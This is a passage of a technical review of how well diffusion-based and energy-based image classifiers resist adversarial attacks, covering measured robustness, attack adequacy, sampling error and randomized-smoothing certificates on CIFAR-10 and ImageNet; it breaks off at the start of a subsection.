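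Nguyen's group report a robust accuracy of 44.23% on ImageNet at 4/255, about two points above the best earlier result they compare with. They measured this with AutoAttack, which overstated the ℓ∞ accuracy of both DiffPure and ADP by a wide margin in Lee and Kim's experiments, so the figure is not comparable with results from PGD and EOT.

They say that the method does not rely on obfuscated gradients, but they also conjecture that the additional noise matters for "deceiving white-box attacks that depend upon estimates from the diffusion model". If the noise works by making the attacker's estimates inaccurate, accuracy should fall sharply once the attack and the test use the same random draws, but most of it should remain if the noise works by compressing perturbations more strongly.

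## Do classifiers built on a diffusion model's denoising error resist attack?

When Chen, Dong and colleagues attacked DiffPure, part of the perturbation survived purification and fooled the ordinary network that classified the cleaned image. They therefore dropped that network and used the diffusion model itself as the classifier. Under ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, this diffusion classifier still classified 35.94% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the score-based classifier got none right. A second version, which adjusts the image before classifying it, reportedly reaches 75.67%, more than any adversarially trained network they tested. The evidence for the first figure is fairly good, but the second depends mostly on an attack that approximates the gradient.

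### A bound in place of the likelihood

The score-based classifier solves a differential equation to compute $\log p(x|y)$. The diffusion classifier settles for a lower bound, which needs no solver. Let $x_1,\dots,x_T$ be increasingly noisy versions of the image $x$. The likelihood is then an average over all the ways in which noise could have been added:

$$p(x|y) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{p_\theta(x, x_1,\dots,x_T|y)}{q(x_1,\dots,x_T|x)}\right],$$

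where $q$ is the process that adds noise and $p_\theta$ is the model's reverse process for label $y$. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so moving the logarithm inside the expectation gives a lower bound.

At each noise level, this bound compares two Gaussians of the same variance. Both describe where the image was one step earlier, but one uses the clean image and the other is the model's guess without it. The penalty for a mismatch grows with the squared distance between their means, which is proportional to the model's error in predicting the noise. This gives

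$$\log p_\theta(x|y) \ge -\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[w_t\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon\|_2^2\right] + C, \qquad x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sigma_t\epsilon.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise that was actually added, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of it, $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the mix of image and noise, $w_t$ weights the noise levels, and $C$ is a small constant. The expectation is the diffusion loss for label $y$, written $L_y(x)$ below. Putting its negative in place of the log-likelihood in Bayes' rule, with equally common classes, gives

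$$p(y|x) = \frac{e^{-L_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{-L_k(x)}}.$$

Chen's group derive this formula for when the bound is exact. It also holds if the gap between the bound and the likelihood is the same for every label, because the gap then cancels. If the gaps differ, the classifier can choose a label other than the one the model's likelihood favors. Many diffusion models also set every $w_t$ to 1, which improves the generated images but further weakens the connection to the likelihood.

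Chen's group estimate $L_y$ by computing the error at every one of the $T$ noise levels, with a single draw of $\epsilon$ at each, and taking the average, because picking levels at random would give the estimate a very high variance. One CIFAR-10 image takes 9.76 seconds this way, against 15.78 for the score-based classifier.

### An example with three labels

Suppose there are three noise levels, and a photograph of a horse produces these (invented) weighted errors:

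| Label | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 40.0 | 22.0 | 8.0 | 23.33 |
| Deer | 41.0 | 23.5 | 8.5 | 24.33 |
| Ship | 43.0 | 26.0 | 9.0 | 26.00 |

The network predicts the noise best when given the label "horse". Relative to horse, deer gets a weight of $e^{-1}\approx0.368$ and ship gets $e^{-2.67}\approx0.069$, so the probabilities are about 70% for horse, 26% for deer and 5% for ship.

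Suppose an attacker alters the photograph slightly. At low noise, the error for horse rises to 41.5 and the error for deer falls to 40.5. At medium noise, the errors change only to 22.2 for horse and 23.4 for deer, and the other numbers stay the same. A classifier that used only the low-noise column would predict "deer". The averages are 23.90 for horse and 24.13 for deer, so the full classifier still predicts "horse", with a probability of about 52%.

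The example assumes that the perturbation has most of its effect at low noise. This is plausible because heavy noise drowns out small changes, but it would take experiments to tell whether it explains a real network's behaviour.

### What survived AutoAttack

Chen's group ran AutoAttack on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. The table compares the diffusion classifier and its robust version with two older generative classifiers and the two best adversarially trained networks in the test:

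| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based generative classifier | 95.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Joint Energy Model | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% |
| Adversarially trained against ℓ∞ | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% |
| Adversarially trained against ℓ2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% |

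The plain diffusion classifier was not trained on adversarial images, yet it did better under ℓ2 attacks than the network trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it scored about half as high as that network. The ℓ∞ limit allows changes up to about 3.5 times as large in ℓ2 norm as the ℓ2 limit does, so a drop in its score was to be expected.

The contrast with the score-based classifier may arise partly because the two evaluate their networks on different inputs. The score-based classifier's probability-flow ODE starts at the attacked image itself and follows a single path without adding noise. If the learned score is wrong at that image, the path begins with that error. The diffusion classifier evaluates its network only on noisy copies of the image, which are more like the network's training inputs.

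Averaging over noise also flattens small bumps in the loss. A wave of wavelength $\lambda$, averaged over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ along the same direction, shrinks by the factor $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$. About three billionths of the wave's height remains when $\sigma$ equals the wavelength, and 82% remains when $\sigma$ is a tenth of it. High noise levels should therefore remove narrow regions where the classifier picks the wrong label, while low noise levels should leave them almost unchanged.

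An ablation on 100 test images partly supports this account. When Chen's group computed the diffusion loss from fewer noise levels, clean accuracy hardly changed, but robust accuracy fell considerably. They attribute the fall to a weaker correlation between the loss and the log-likelihood.

The same result is also evidence against the idea that random gradients protect the classifier. Using fewer levels leaves fewer noise draws to average, so the attacker's gradients become more erratic. If erratic gradients were stopping the attack, the shortened version should have looked more robust.

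The group shortened the sum in two ways, keeping either only the least noisy levels or levels spread evenly over the whole range. If heavy noise provided the protection, as the smoothing account suggests, the second method should have preserved more of the protection, but the two gave similar results. With 100 images, the standard error can reach five percentage points, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

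### Was the attack on it weaker?

Another possible explanation for the 35.94% is that the attack was weaker than the one on the score-based classifier, but this seems unlikely to account for much of it. Computing the gradient of the diffusion loss requires neither an ODE solver nor second derivatives, and AutoAttack includes a loss that still works when the label probabilities are extreme. Chen's group report that their classifier's gradients are about as large as those of adversarially trained networks. Gradients from different noise draws were also nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 98%.

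They tested only one perturbation size per norm. Testing larger sizes would have taken little compute and shown whether accuracy falls to zero as the limit grows, as it must if the attack works properly.

The two classifiers also use different networks. Zimmermann and colleagues trained theirs for likelihood, whereas Chen's group used an existing diffusion model designed to generate images. The difference in robustness could come from the network, the weighting of the noise levels or the switch from ODE likelihood to denoising error. To separate these, one could compute the ODE likelihood with the newer network and attack the resulting classifier. If its accuracy fell to zero again, one could attribute the robustness to the denoising error.

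A failed experiment by Chen's group shows more directly that a good generative model can be a poor classifier. To save time, they changed the network's last layer to predict the noise for all ten labels at once. Trained in the usual way, this "multi-head" model generated images as good as the original's and had almost identical loss curves, but it labelled only 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its noise predictions for the ten labels were nearly the same as one another.

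They then trained the multi-head model with the cross-entropy loss, which rewards correct labels directly. Accuracy on clean test images rose to 82.48%, but robust accuracy was 0%, and the model could no longer generate anything except noise. So the attack can defeat a classifier that performs the same computation with the same random draws. The result also suggests that the protection depends on how well the network denoises, and that comparing errors over many noise levels is not enough by itself. (The group finally trained the multi-head model to imitate the original one, which gave a usable classifier.)

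### Raising the likelihood first

The Robust Diffusion Classifier adds a step before classification. Chen's group had found that the diffusion loss is much higher on adversarial images than an ideal model's would be, so they tried to move each input to a place where the loss is lower. Since the true label is unknown, they use the loss of the model without any label:

$$\min_{\hat x}\ \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[w_t\|\epsilon_\theta(\hat x_t,t)-\epsilon\|_2^2\right] \quad\text{with}\quad \|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le\frac{8}{255}.$$

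Likelihood maximisation adjusts the image in five gradient steps with momentum, each using one randomly chosen noise level and one draw of noise. The diffusion classifier then labels the adjusted image $\hat x$. The adjustment is limited because too large a change could turn the picture into another class. In tests on 100 images, robust accuracy rose and then fell as the limit grew.

This is a form of purification and can be combined with an ordinary classifier. With a WideResNet, it gave a robust accuracy of 71.68%. But when Chen's group computed the loss in each step over all noise levels instead of one random level, robust accuracy dropped to 2.34%. The two versions minimise the same loss on average and differ only in how random their steps are.

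Chen's group argue that the extra randomness removes adversarial examples by smoothing the classifier, rather than merely confusing the attacker, and say they averaged gradients over 100 draws. The fixed-seed experiments on DiffPure are a reason for caution, since most of that purifier's apparent robustness disappeared once the attacker knew the draws. The same test would show how much of the 71.68% depends on the attacker not knowing them.

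The diffusion classifier depends much less on this randomness. In its slower form, without the multi-head network, it reached 80.07% with random noise levels in the first step and 73.24% with all noise levels. Randomness that confuses the attack could therefore explain about seven points, but not the rise from 35.94% to 73.24%.

### How strong was the attack on the robust version?

An attacker needs second derivatives to compute the exact gradient through likelihood maximisation, because its steps already use gradients. By default, Chen's group used BPDA instead, computing gradients as if likelihood maximisation left the image unchanged.

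BPDA had greatly overstated the robustness of DiffPure and other purifiers, so the group compared it with exact gradients. Memory limits allowed this only for a version with a single adjustment step:

| Adjustment steps | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BPDA | 69.92% |
| 1 | Exact gradient | 69.53% |
| 5 | BPDA | 75.67% |
| 5 | BPDA with a penalty on the diffusion loss | 77.54% |

The exact gradient fooled the classifier on just two more images out of 512. Chen's group conclude that BPDA is strong enough. For one step, this is good evidence, and it matters more than the small difference suggests. A single adjustment step takes robust accuracy from about 36% to almost 70% even when the attacker has the exact gradient. (The version with one step probably used the multi-head network and the plain classifier did not, so the comparison is rough.)

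The approximation could be much worse with five steps than with one. Suppose the loss has gradient (1, 1) along two directions, and each adjustment step shrinks changes in the first direction to 60% and leaves the second alone. After one step, the true gradient is (0.6, 1). BPDA follows (1, 1) and achieves 97% of the increase in loss that an ℓ2 attacker could get with the true gradient. After five steps, the true gradient is (0.08, 1), and BPDA achieves only 76%.

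This is a particular concern here because an attack that raises the diffusion loss for the true label will often raise the loss without a label too, and the adjustment then works to undo that change. BPDA does not account for this effect.

The memory problem also looks solvable. The attacker could use checkpointing at every adjustment step and differentiate the average over noise levels one level at a time. Five steps should then need little more memory than one, although they would take longer.

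Even the one-step test may not have accounted for randomness. The adjustment uses a random noise level, so its exact gradient changes from draw to draw, and Chen's group do not mention averaging it. They did test averaging over one, five and ten draws on 64 images, and robust accuracy was 68.75% each time. But they describe this as a test of the standard defence, which they attacked with BPDA by default, and BPDA ignores the most random part of the gradient.

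The other adaptive attacks provide less evidence than their number suggests. One used a penalty to find adversarial images with a low diffusion loss, because the adjustment might leave such images unchanged. It used penalty weights of 0, 1 and 10 and counted an image as broken if any of them worked. A weight of 0 removes the penalty, so this attack should do at least as well as an ordinary one. It did worse than the standard attack, which suggests that its basic loss was weaker.

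Chen's group also tried altering an image so that its class scores matched those of an image from another class, the approach that had defeated the deep Bayes classifier. The attack failed: robust accuracy was 90.04%, slightly above the clean accuracy of 89.85%. This result is no evidence that a better attack would also fail.

### What the 75.67% is worth

The headline accuracy does not correspond to a whole number of correct answers on the 512 test images. It falls between 75.59% (387 correct) and 75.78% (388 correct). Chen's group do not explain the figure, which could be an average over several runs or a mistake. Either way, the discrepancy is about a tenth of a percentage point.

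Sampling error matters more. The lead over the best adversarially trained network is 4.77 percentage points, or about 24 images. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.757\times0.243+0.709\times0.291}{512}}\approx 2.8\text{ points},$$

and the 95% interval would run from −0.6 to 10.2 points. Both classifiers probably struggle with many of the same images, which would narrow the interval. With a net lead of 24 images, the difference is statistically significant if they disagree on fewer than about 150 of the 512, a number the paper does not report.

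The slower version, at 80.07%, leads by more than nine points. The multi-head version has a smaller lead but takes 1.43 seconds per image instead of 9.86. Chance is very unlikely to produce the larger lead, so the possibility that the attack was too weak is a more serious concern than the sample size. A better attack can easily remove five points, as the results for purifiers show.

The samples from other datasets were even smaller. On 128 images from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the robust version scored 53.12% and the plain one 39.06%. The group lists 42.67% for the best adversarially trained network, but that figure probably comes from a different set of images, because no whole number of correct answers out of 128 gives it. On 256 images from a nine-class version of ImageNet, at a limit of 4/255, the robust version scored 58.40% and the best adversarially trained network 56.64%,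 a lead of four or five images.

All these measurements come from the developers of the defence. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) still lists adversarial robustness among the advantages of diffusion classifiers, but it cites the 2024 paper for this and presents no new attack. Results from an outside group that attacked all five adjustment steps with exact gradients would be the strongest evidence.

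### A perfect classifier that has seen the answers

Chen's group also give a theoretical reason to expect robustness. They calculate what an optimal diffusion model would do and find that AutoAttack changes none of the labels a classifier based on it assigns, under either norm.

The calculation starts from a finite set of images $D$, of which $D_y$ are those with label $y$. Given a noisy picture $x_t$, the lowest possible squared error comes from averaging over all images in $D_y$ that could have produced it. An image $x^{(i)}$ would have required the noise

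$$\frac{x_t-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x^{(i)}}{\sigma_t} = \epsilon + \frac{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}{\sigma_t}\left(x-x^{(i)}\right),$$

and the optimal model weights each candidate by $s_i$, the probability that $x_t$ came from it. Since the weights sum to one, the true noise $\epsilon$ cancels in the prediction error:

$$L_y(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}\Big\|\sum_i s_i\left(x-x^{(i)}\right)\Big\|_2^2\right].$$

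At low noise, nearly all the weight goes to the nearest image in the class, so with $w_t=1$ the loss is approximately the squared distance to that image divided by the noise variance. The optimal classifier is therefore a softened form of nearest-neighbour classification, which gives an image the label of the most similar stored example.

The set $D$ contains both the training and test images, with their correct labels. Under the ℓ2 limit, an attacked horse photograph is therefore at most 0.5 away from its original, which is stored in $D$ as a horse. To change the nearest-neighbour label, the attacker must move the photograph closer to an image of another class than to its original. This is impossible if no image of another class lies within a distance of 1 of the original. Under the ℓ∞ limit, the corresponding distance is about 3.5. The 100% shows that CIFAR-10 images of different classes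 are far enough apart for a classifier to resist these attacks when it has the test images and their correct labels stored.

This result is weak evidence about accurate density models in general, because the optimal model puts all its probability on the stored pictures. It would recognize a new photograph of a horse only if the photograph resembled a stored one pixel by pixel. A more informative version would store only the training images, but its clean accuracy would probably be poor, as it was for ABS, which also relied on Euclidean distance.

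So the theory does not really predict that better diffusion models will make more robust classifiers. The best evidence for that idea is still the cross-entropy experiment, in which the model lost its robustness along with its ability to denoise.

### From JEM to adversarial training

The Joint Energy Model (JEM) combines classification and density modelling in a different way. An ordinary classifier puts out a number $f(x)[y]$ for each label. JEM interprets these numbers as a joint density:

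$$p(x,y)=\frac{e^{f(x)[y]}}{Z}, \qquad E(x) = -\log\sum_y e^{f(x)[y]}.$$

$Z$ is a constant that makes the density integrate to one, and $E(x)$ is the energy of an image, which is low where the density is high. Nobody can compute $Z$, but it cancels in $p(y|x)$, so JEM labels images in a single pass like any other network. It differs only in its training, which rewards correct labels but also lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images the model generates.

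The diffusion classifier also fits this description, with the diffusion loss as its energy. But JEM needs slow random sampling during training and can be unstable.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, studied how the energy changes when PGD alters an image. They compared six CIFAR-10 models, including a later variant of JEM called SADAJEM, two standard forms of adversarial training, and their own method, EB-JDAT:

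| Model | Mean energy change | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 10.18 | 0.06% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.28% |
| SADAJEM | 2.66 | 43.64% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 1.46 | 55.08% |
| TRADES (adversarial training) | 1.01 | 56.10% |
| EB-JDAT | 0.89 | 66.12% |

More robust models show a smaller change in energy between clean and adversarial images, and Jiang's group conclude that aligning the two energies brings robustness. The pattern alone does not establish this. Dividing all of a network's outputs by ten would usually shrink the energy change without changing any label. A network whose outputs hardly react to small perturbations will also have both a small energy change and stable labels, even if neither causes the other.

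EB-JDAT builds the alignment into training. For each training image, it searches for a perturbation of at most 8/255 that raises the energy, then updates the network to lower the perturbed image's energy. It also trains the network to label perturbed images correctly and keeps JEM's density objective.

The paper's introduction reports a robust accuracy of 68.76% under AutoAttack, but its detailed results give that figure for a 20-step PGD attack and list 66.12% for AutoAttack, or 66.30% in the best run. The claimed lead of 10.78 points over earlier methods also matches 66.30%, so about 66% is the number to use. The model uses no random draws or optimisation at test time, so AutoAttack is a much more suitable test for it than for the Robust Diffusion Classifier.

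Most of this robustness seems to come from adversarial training rather than the density model. In an ablation on a closely related version of EB-JDAT, Jiang and colleagues removed both energy terms and trained only on correct labels for perturbed images. The resulting model classified 62.96% of images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 64.61% for the full method. The energy terms mainly kept training from collapsing, which it did at epoch 41 without them, and enabled the model to generate images.

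EB-JDAT's lead over other methods also depends on the comparison. It leads adversarial training on the original dataset by more than ten points. Its lead over a network of the same size trained with a million extra images from a diffusion model is about three points on CIFAR-10, and both score about 35.6% on CIFAR-100. However, EB-JDAT needs far less computation, an estimated 67 hours on one graphics processor compared with more than 1,400.

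### A likelihood without denoising

Some generative classifiers use neither noise nor energies. Chen, Inouye and Gao's classifier uses a visual autoregressive (VAR) model, which turns an image into a sequence of discrete symbols (tokens) and predicts them from coarse to fine. The likelihood is the product of the predicted probabilities, so computing it takes one pass through the model per label, whereas a diffusion classifier needs dozens or hundreds.

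They did not test it against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, but one of their observations suggests a possible attack. When they added a little random noise to the features from which the tokens are computed, the reconstructed image looked the same, but 69% of the tokens changed and the likelihoods changed noticeably. An attacker could search for the token changes that most favour a wrong label. Converting features to tokens involves rounding to the nearest entry in a list, which would block plain gradients, so an evaluation without BPDA or a query attack could easily overestimate robustness.

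Chen, Inouye and Gao reduced the instability by averaging the likelihood over several noisy copies of the features. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this raised clean accuracy from 83.30% to 88.26%. The diffusion classifier also averages over noise, so attacking the VAR classifier with and without this averaging would help show whether the diffusion classifier's robustness comes from averaging or denoising.

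They also found that larger VAR models generated better images but classified worse, with accuracy falling from 83.30% for the smallest model to 64.96% for the largest. The larger models predicted image tokens well even when given the wrong label. Scaling up the generative model therefore does not reliably improve a generative classifier, let alone make it robust.

### The networks that lead the rankings

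The leading models on RobustBench are discriminative networks with adversarial training. According to Huang and colleagues, the most effective method adds large numbers of synthetic images from a diffusion model to the training data. The 70.90% network in the comparison above was trained this way. The diffusion model is not used after training, so the finished classifier is fast and deterministic, and an attacker can compute its exact gradient in one pass.

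Huang's group extend the method by also using the diffusion model's internal features. During adversarial training, they also train the classifier to produce features for the attacked image that resemble the diffusion model's features for a slightly noisy copy of the original. They report consistent gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

Diffusion features do not provide enough robustness by themselves. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) trained small classifiers on frozen diffusion features and reported up to 56% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The same classifier scored 44.38% under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size and is one of the attacks in AutoAttack. AutoAttack should reduce accuracy at least as much as any attack it includes, so at least one of the two did not run properly. Huang's group report that the accuracy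 of this approach drops substantially when the attacker averages over the random noise. When they fixed the noise in their own similar classifier, it withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network but was not competitive with adversarial training.

RobustBench does not accept defences that make random choices or run an optimisation loop at test time, because adaptive attacks have often broken them and evaluating them takes a lot of compute. The Robust Diffusion Classifier does both, so it has not gone through the same public testing as the top-ranked networks, and its absence from the ranking is not evidence that it is weaker than they are.

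## What can be proved about the robustness of a diffusion classifier?

The accuracies that Chen's group measured under attack are upper bounds, and a better attack could lower them. A certificate proves that no change below a given size alters the label of a particular image, so the share of test images with both a correct label and a certificate is a lower bound that no better attack can reduce. An image without a certificate may still be robust, because the proof may be too weak to show it.

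In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) certify that a variant of their diffusion classifier correctly labels 70.7% of the CIFAR-10 images they tested under any change with an ℓ2 norm below 0.5. For the plain diffusion classifier, they can prove robustness only to changes with a norm close to zero.

### Voting on noisy copies

The 70.7% comes from randomised smoothing, the technique behind the approximate certificate for score-based purification. Take any classifier $f$, add Gaussian noise to the image many times, and let $f$ label each noisy copy. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give:

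$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ P\left(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\right), \qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the formula behind that certificate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The guaranteed radius $R$ depends on $\sigma$, the probability $p_A$ of the most common label, and the probability $p_B$ of the runner-up. Researchers often set $p_B$ to its highest possible value, $1-p_A$, which simplifies the formula to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

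In the one-dimensional example with the boundary at zero, an input of 0.2 is 0.2 from the boundary. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a noisy copy keeps label A unless the noise falls below −0.8 standard deviations, so $p_A$ is 78.8%. The formula converts 78.8% back into 0.8 standard deviations and gives $R = 0.25\times0.8 = 0.2$, the true distance.

For images, nobody knows the shape of the region that $f$ labels "horse", so the proof uses the worst shape compatible with $p_A$, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image moves the cloud of noisy copies straight towards the boundary, just as in one dimension. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the two probabilities alone can't guarantee a larger radius.

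Computing $p_A$ exactly is infeasible for a neural network, so we estimate it from samples. Suppose $f$ labels 9,900 out of 10,000 noisy copies "horse", again with $\sigma = 0.25$. Then, with 99.9% confidence, $p_A$ is at least 98.65%, which gives a radius of $0.25\times2.21\approx0.55$. With 9,000 votes for "horse", the radius would be 0.31. Even a unanimous vote would certify a radius of only 0.80, because 10,000 samples are too few to establish that $p_A$ exceeds 99.93%. More noise raises this maximum radius but makes the copies harder to classify.

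### A limit on the slope

Chen's group first tried to certify the diffusion classifier without voting, by bounding how fast its label probabilities can change. If no probability can change by more than $L$ (the Lipschitz constant) per unit of distance, an attacker must move the input at least $(p_A-p_B)/(2L)$ to close the gap between the probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ of two labels. Multiplying the bounds for an ordinary network's layers gives a bound for the whole network, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that this bound is typically far too large.

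The diffusion classifier allows a different approach because its loss is an average over Gaussian noise. Moving the image by a distance $\delta$ moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, and the old and new clouds overlap. The average of any quantity between 0 and 1 can therefore change by at most

$$2\Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{2\sigma}\right)-1 \approx 0.4\,\frac{\delta}{\sigma},$$

whatever the network does. For a move of 0.5, this is 0.68 at a noise level of 0.25 and 0.20 at a noise level of 1.

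The squared error per colour value stays between 0 and 1 if one clips the network's estimate of the clean image to the valid colour range, which the proof assumes. Combining all $T$ noise levels, Chen and colleagues obtain the radius

$$R = \frac{\sqrt2\,(p_A-p_B)}{\left(\sqrt{2/\pi}+2/\sqrt D\right)\frac1T\sum_t w_t/\sigma_t},$$

where $D$ is the number of colour values and $w_t$ is the weight of noise level $\sigma_t$. Low noise levels can make the sum large, because each weight is divided by the noise level.

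This radius cannot exceed 0.39, even with complete certainty about the label. The average radius on real images was only 0.0002, about a twentieth of one step in a single colour value. The paper's main text gives an average of 0.156, but according to the appendix, this figure requires changing the weights, for instance by ignoring all noise levels up to 0.5. Equal weights gave an average of 0.009 and, in a separate test, lowered clean accuracy from 94.92% to 85.76%.

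The radius is small because the losses for different labels are very close. The cap of 0.39 implies that the bound lets each label's loss change by about 3.6 per unit of distance, so a radius of 0.0002 corresponds to a gap of only about 0.0015 between the losses of the two best labels.

The true slope may be much smaller than the bound. Chen's group searched for the steepest slope in the classifier's output, and the largest they found was below 0.02, whereas the cap implies $L\approx1.3$. The search can't replace the proof because it could have missed a steeper point, just as an attack can miss an adversarial example.

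Smoothing gives larger radii because it does not assume the steepest possible slope along the attacker's whole path. When the classifier gives nearly all noisy copies the same label, a small change to the input can alter only a few of those labels.

### Classifying an image that is already noisy

For smoothing to work, the classifier must label noisy copies of an image correctly. The plain diffusion classifier treats its input as a clean image, so Chen's group built noised diffusion classifiers, which estimate the likelihood of an image $x_\tau$ that already contains noise of level $\sigma_\tau$. These classifiers use only noise levels above $\sigma_\tau$.

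Their exact version uses a lower bound on $\log p(x_\tau|y)$. At each higher noise level, it computes the expected picture one step earlier, given $x_\tau$, and compares this with the model's prediction for label $y$. The approximate version, described next, performs better.

1. The network estimates the clean image from $x_\tau$ once, without a label.
2. The classifier adds more noise to $x_\tau$, producing a noisier picture $x_t$.
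3. The network estimates the clean image from $x_t$ once for each label.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 at many noise levels, the classifier picks the label whose estimates are closest to the one from step 1.

In symbols, the loss for label $y$ is

$$L_y(x_\tau)=\sum_{t>\tau}w_t\left\|h(x_\tau,\sigma_\tau)-h(x_t,\sigma_t,y)\right\|_2^2,$$

where $h$ is the network's estimate of the clean image. If the first estimate looks like a horse, the label "horse" should help the network reproduce it from the noisier picture, while "ship" should pull the new estimate away from it.

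The approximation acts like an average of the exact version over many noisy pictures, and needs one extra network call. With 100 noise levels, it certified 50.8% of images at a radius of 0.75, compared with 35.7% for the exact version. Denoising the picture first and then running the plain diffusion classifier certified 41.2%.

Part of the exact version's problem is the choice of weights. When Chen's group gave the plain diffusion classifier the weights that make its loss a true likelihood bound, it labelled only 44.53% of clean images correctly. With the weights used to train the network, it labelled 94.92% correctly. The diffusion classifier that works well therefore does not compare likelihood bounds in the strict sense.

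### Certified accuracy and its cost

The table lists the approximate version's certified accuracy with 1,000 noise levels. Chen's group tested 512 CIFAR-10 images, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The last column lists the largest ℓ∞ limit that fits within each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | ℓ∞ limit covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.2% | 1.15/255 |
| 0.5 | 70.7% | 2.3/255 |
| 0.75 | 54.5% | 3.45/255 |
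| 1.0 | 38.2% | 4.6/255 |

Clean accuracy is 91.2% for the first three rows. The last row comes from a version with more noise and a clean accuracy of 77.3%. The best earlier method in the comparison was DensePure, a purifier that used extra training data. It reached a certified accuracy of 76.6% at 0.25 and 64.6% at 0.5.

These numbers measure how well the classifier handles Gaussian noise, because smoothing turns that ability into a robustness guarantee for any classifier. They don't show that classifying by likelihood makes the labels robust.

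Certifying one image at this setting takes

$$10{,}000\text{ copies}\times10\text{ labels}\times1{,}000\text{ noise levels}=10^8$$

network calls. (The paper states $10^9$, ten times what its own formula gives.) Using the same noisy picture for every label cancels some of the random error and makes fewer noise levels sufficient. With 100 levels, the cost falls to $10^7$ calls and certified accuracy at 0.25 is still 80.7%. Cohen's group needed about 100,000 calls to a smaller, ordinary network, which took 15 seconds per image.

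On ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, Chen and colleagues estimate that $10^8$ calls would take about 35 days per image on one graphics processor. Discarding unlikely labels early reduces this to about 28 hours. They certified 38.3% of these images at a radius of 0.5, using 1,000 copies of each.

Several later papers improve smoothing itself. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses a separate noise level for each image, since some images tolerate more noise than others. The guarantee then requires a second certificate showing that the chosen noise level stays the same throughout the region, and the guaranteed radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports relative gains of 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75 over earlier methods that adapt the noise. The method takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing.

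In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) work with ordinary classifiers that label images after a diffusion model has denoised them. The denoiser estimates the noise inaccurately and leaves errors in the image, so they train the classifier on the errors most likely to make it mislabel the image. They claim the best certified ℓ2 results so far on CIFAR-10.

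*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports an improvement of up to 6.4% over the standard denoise-then-classify method at 0.5. Chen's group measured 59.76% for that method when they reproduced it, so the improved figure is probably around 66%, below the group's own 70.7%. The gains in these papers are relative to different baselines, so they don't by themselves establish which method is best.

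### Why an ℓ2 certificate does not cover 8/255

An ℓ∞ attacker can change all 3,072 colour values at once, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius $R$ covers ℓ∞ changes only up to $R/\sqrt{3072}$, the value in the last column of the table. The certified 70.7% therefore does not guarantee robustness to the attacks at 8/255 for which Chen's group had reported 35.94% and 75.67%, because those changes can reach an ℓ2 length of 1.74.

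Certifying a radius of 1.74 takes far more noise. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the classifier would have to label all but about one in 4,000 noisy copies correctly, and even if it labeled all of 10,000 sampled copies correctly, the certified radius would be only 1.60. With $\sigma = 1$, labeling about 96% of copies correctly would be enough, but the standard deviation of the noise would equal the whole range from black to white.

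Other types of noise are unlikely to help much. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for any noise that protects every possible classifier against ℓ∞ changes, the variance of the noise in almost every colour value must grow in proportion to the number of dimensions. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) finds that Gaussian noise is essentially the best choice in terms of how the guarantee scales with dimension.

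*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves a similar barrier for ℓ∞ limits of order $1/\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions. For CIFAR-10, $1/\sqrt d$ is 4.6/255, but the theorem does not specify the constant factor, so it does not strictly rule out a certificate at 8/255.

The barrier applies to proofs that use only the probability of a correct vote. A proof that also used the structure of the diffusion classifier might do better. Chen and colleagues show that a limit on the slope of $f$ would enlarge the radius of the smoothed classifier, but they found no closed formula for the improvement.

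### From the expectation to the program

The theorem describes a classifier $g$ that uses the exact probability of each vote. A real program can only estimate these probabilities from a finite sample, which can cause errors in two places.

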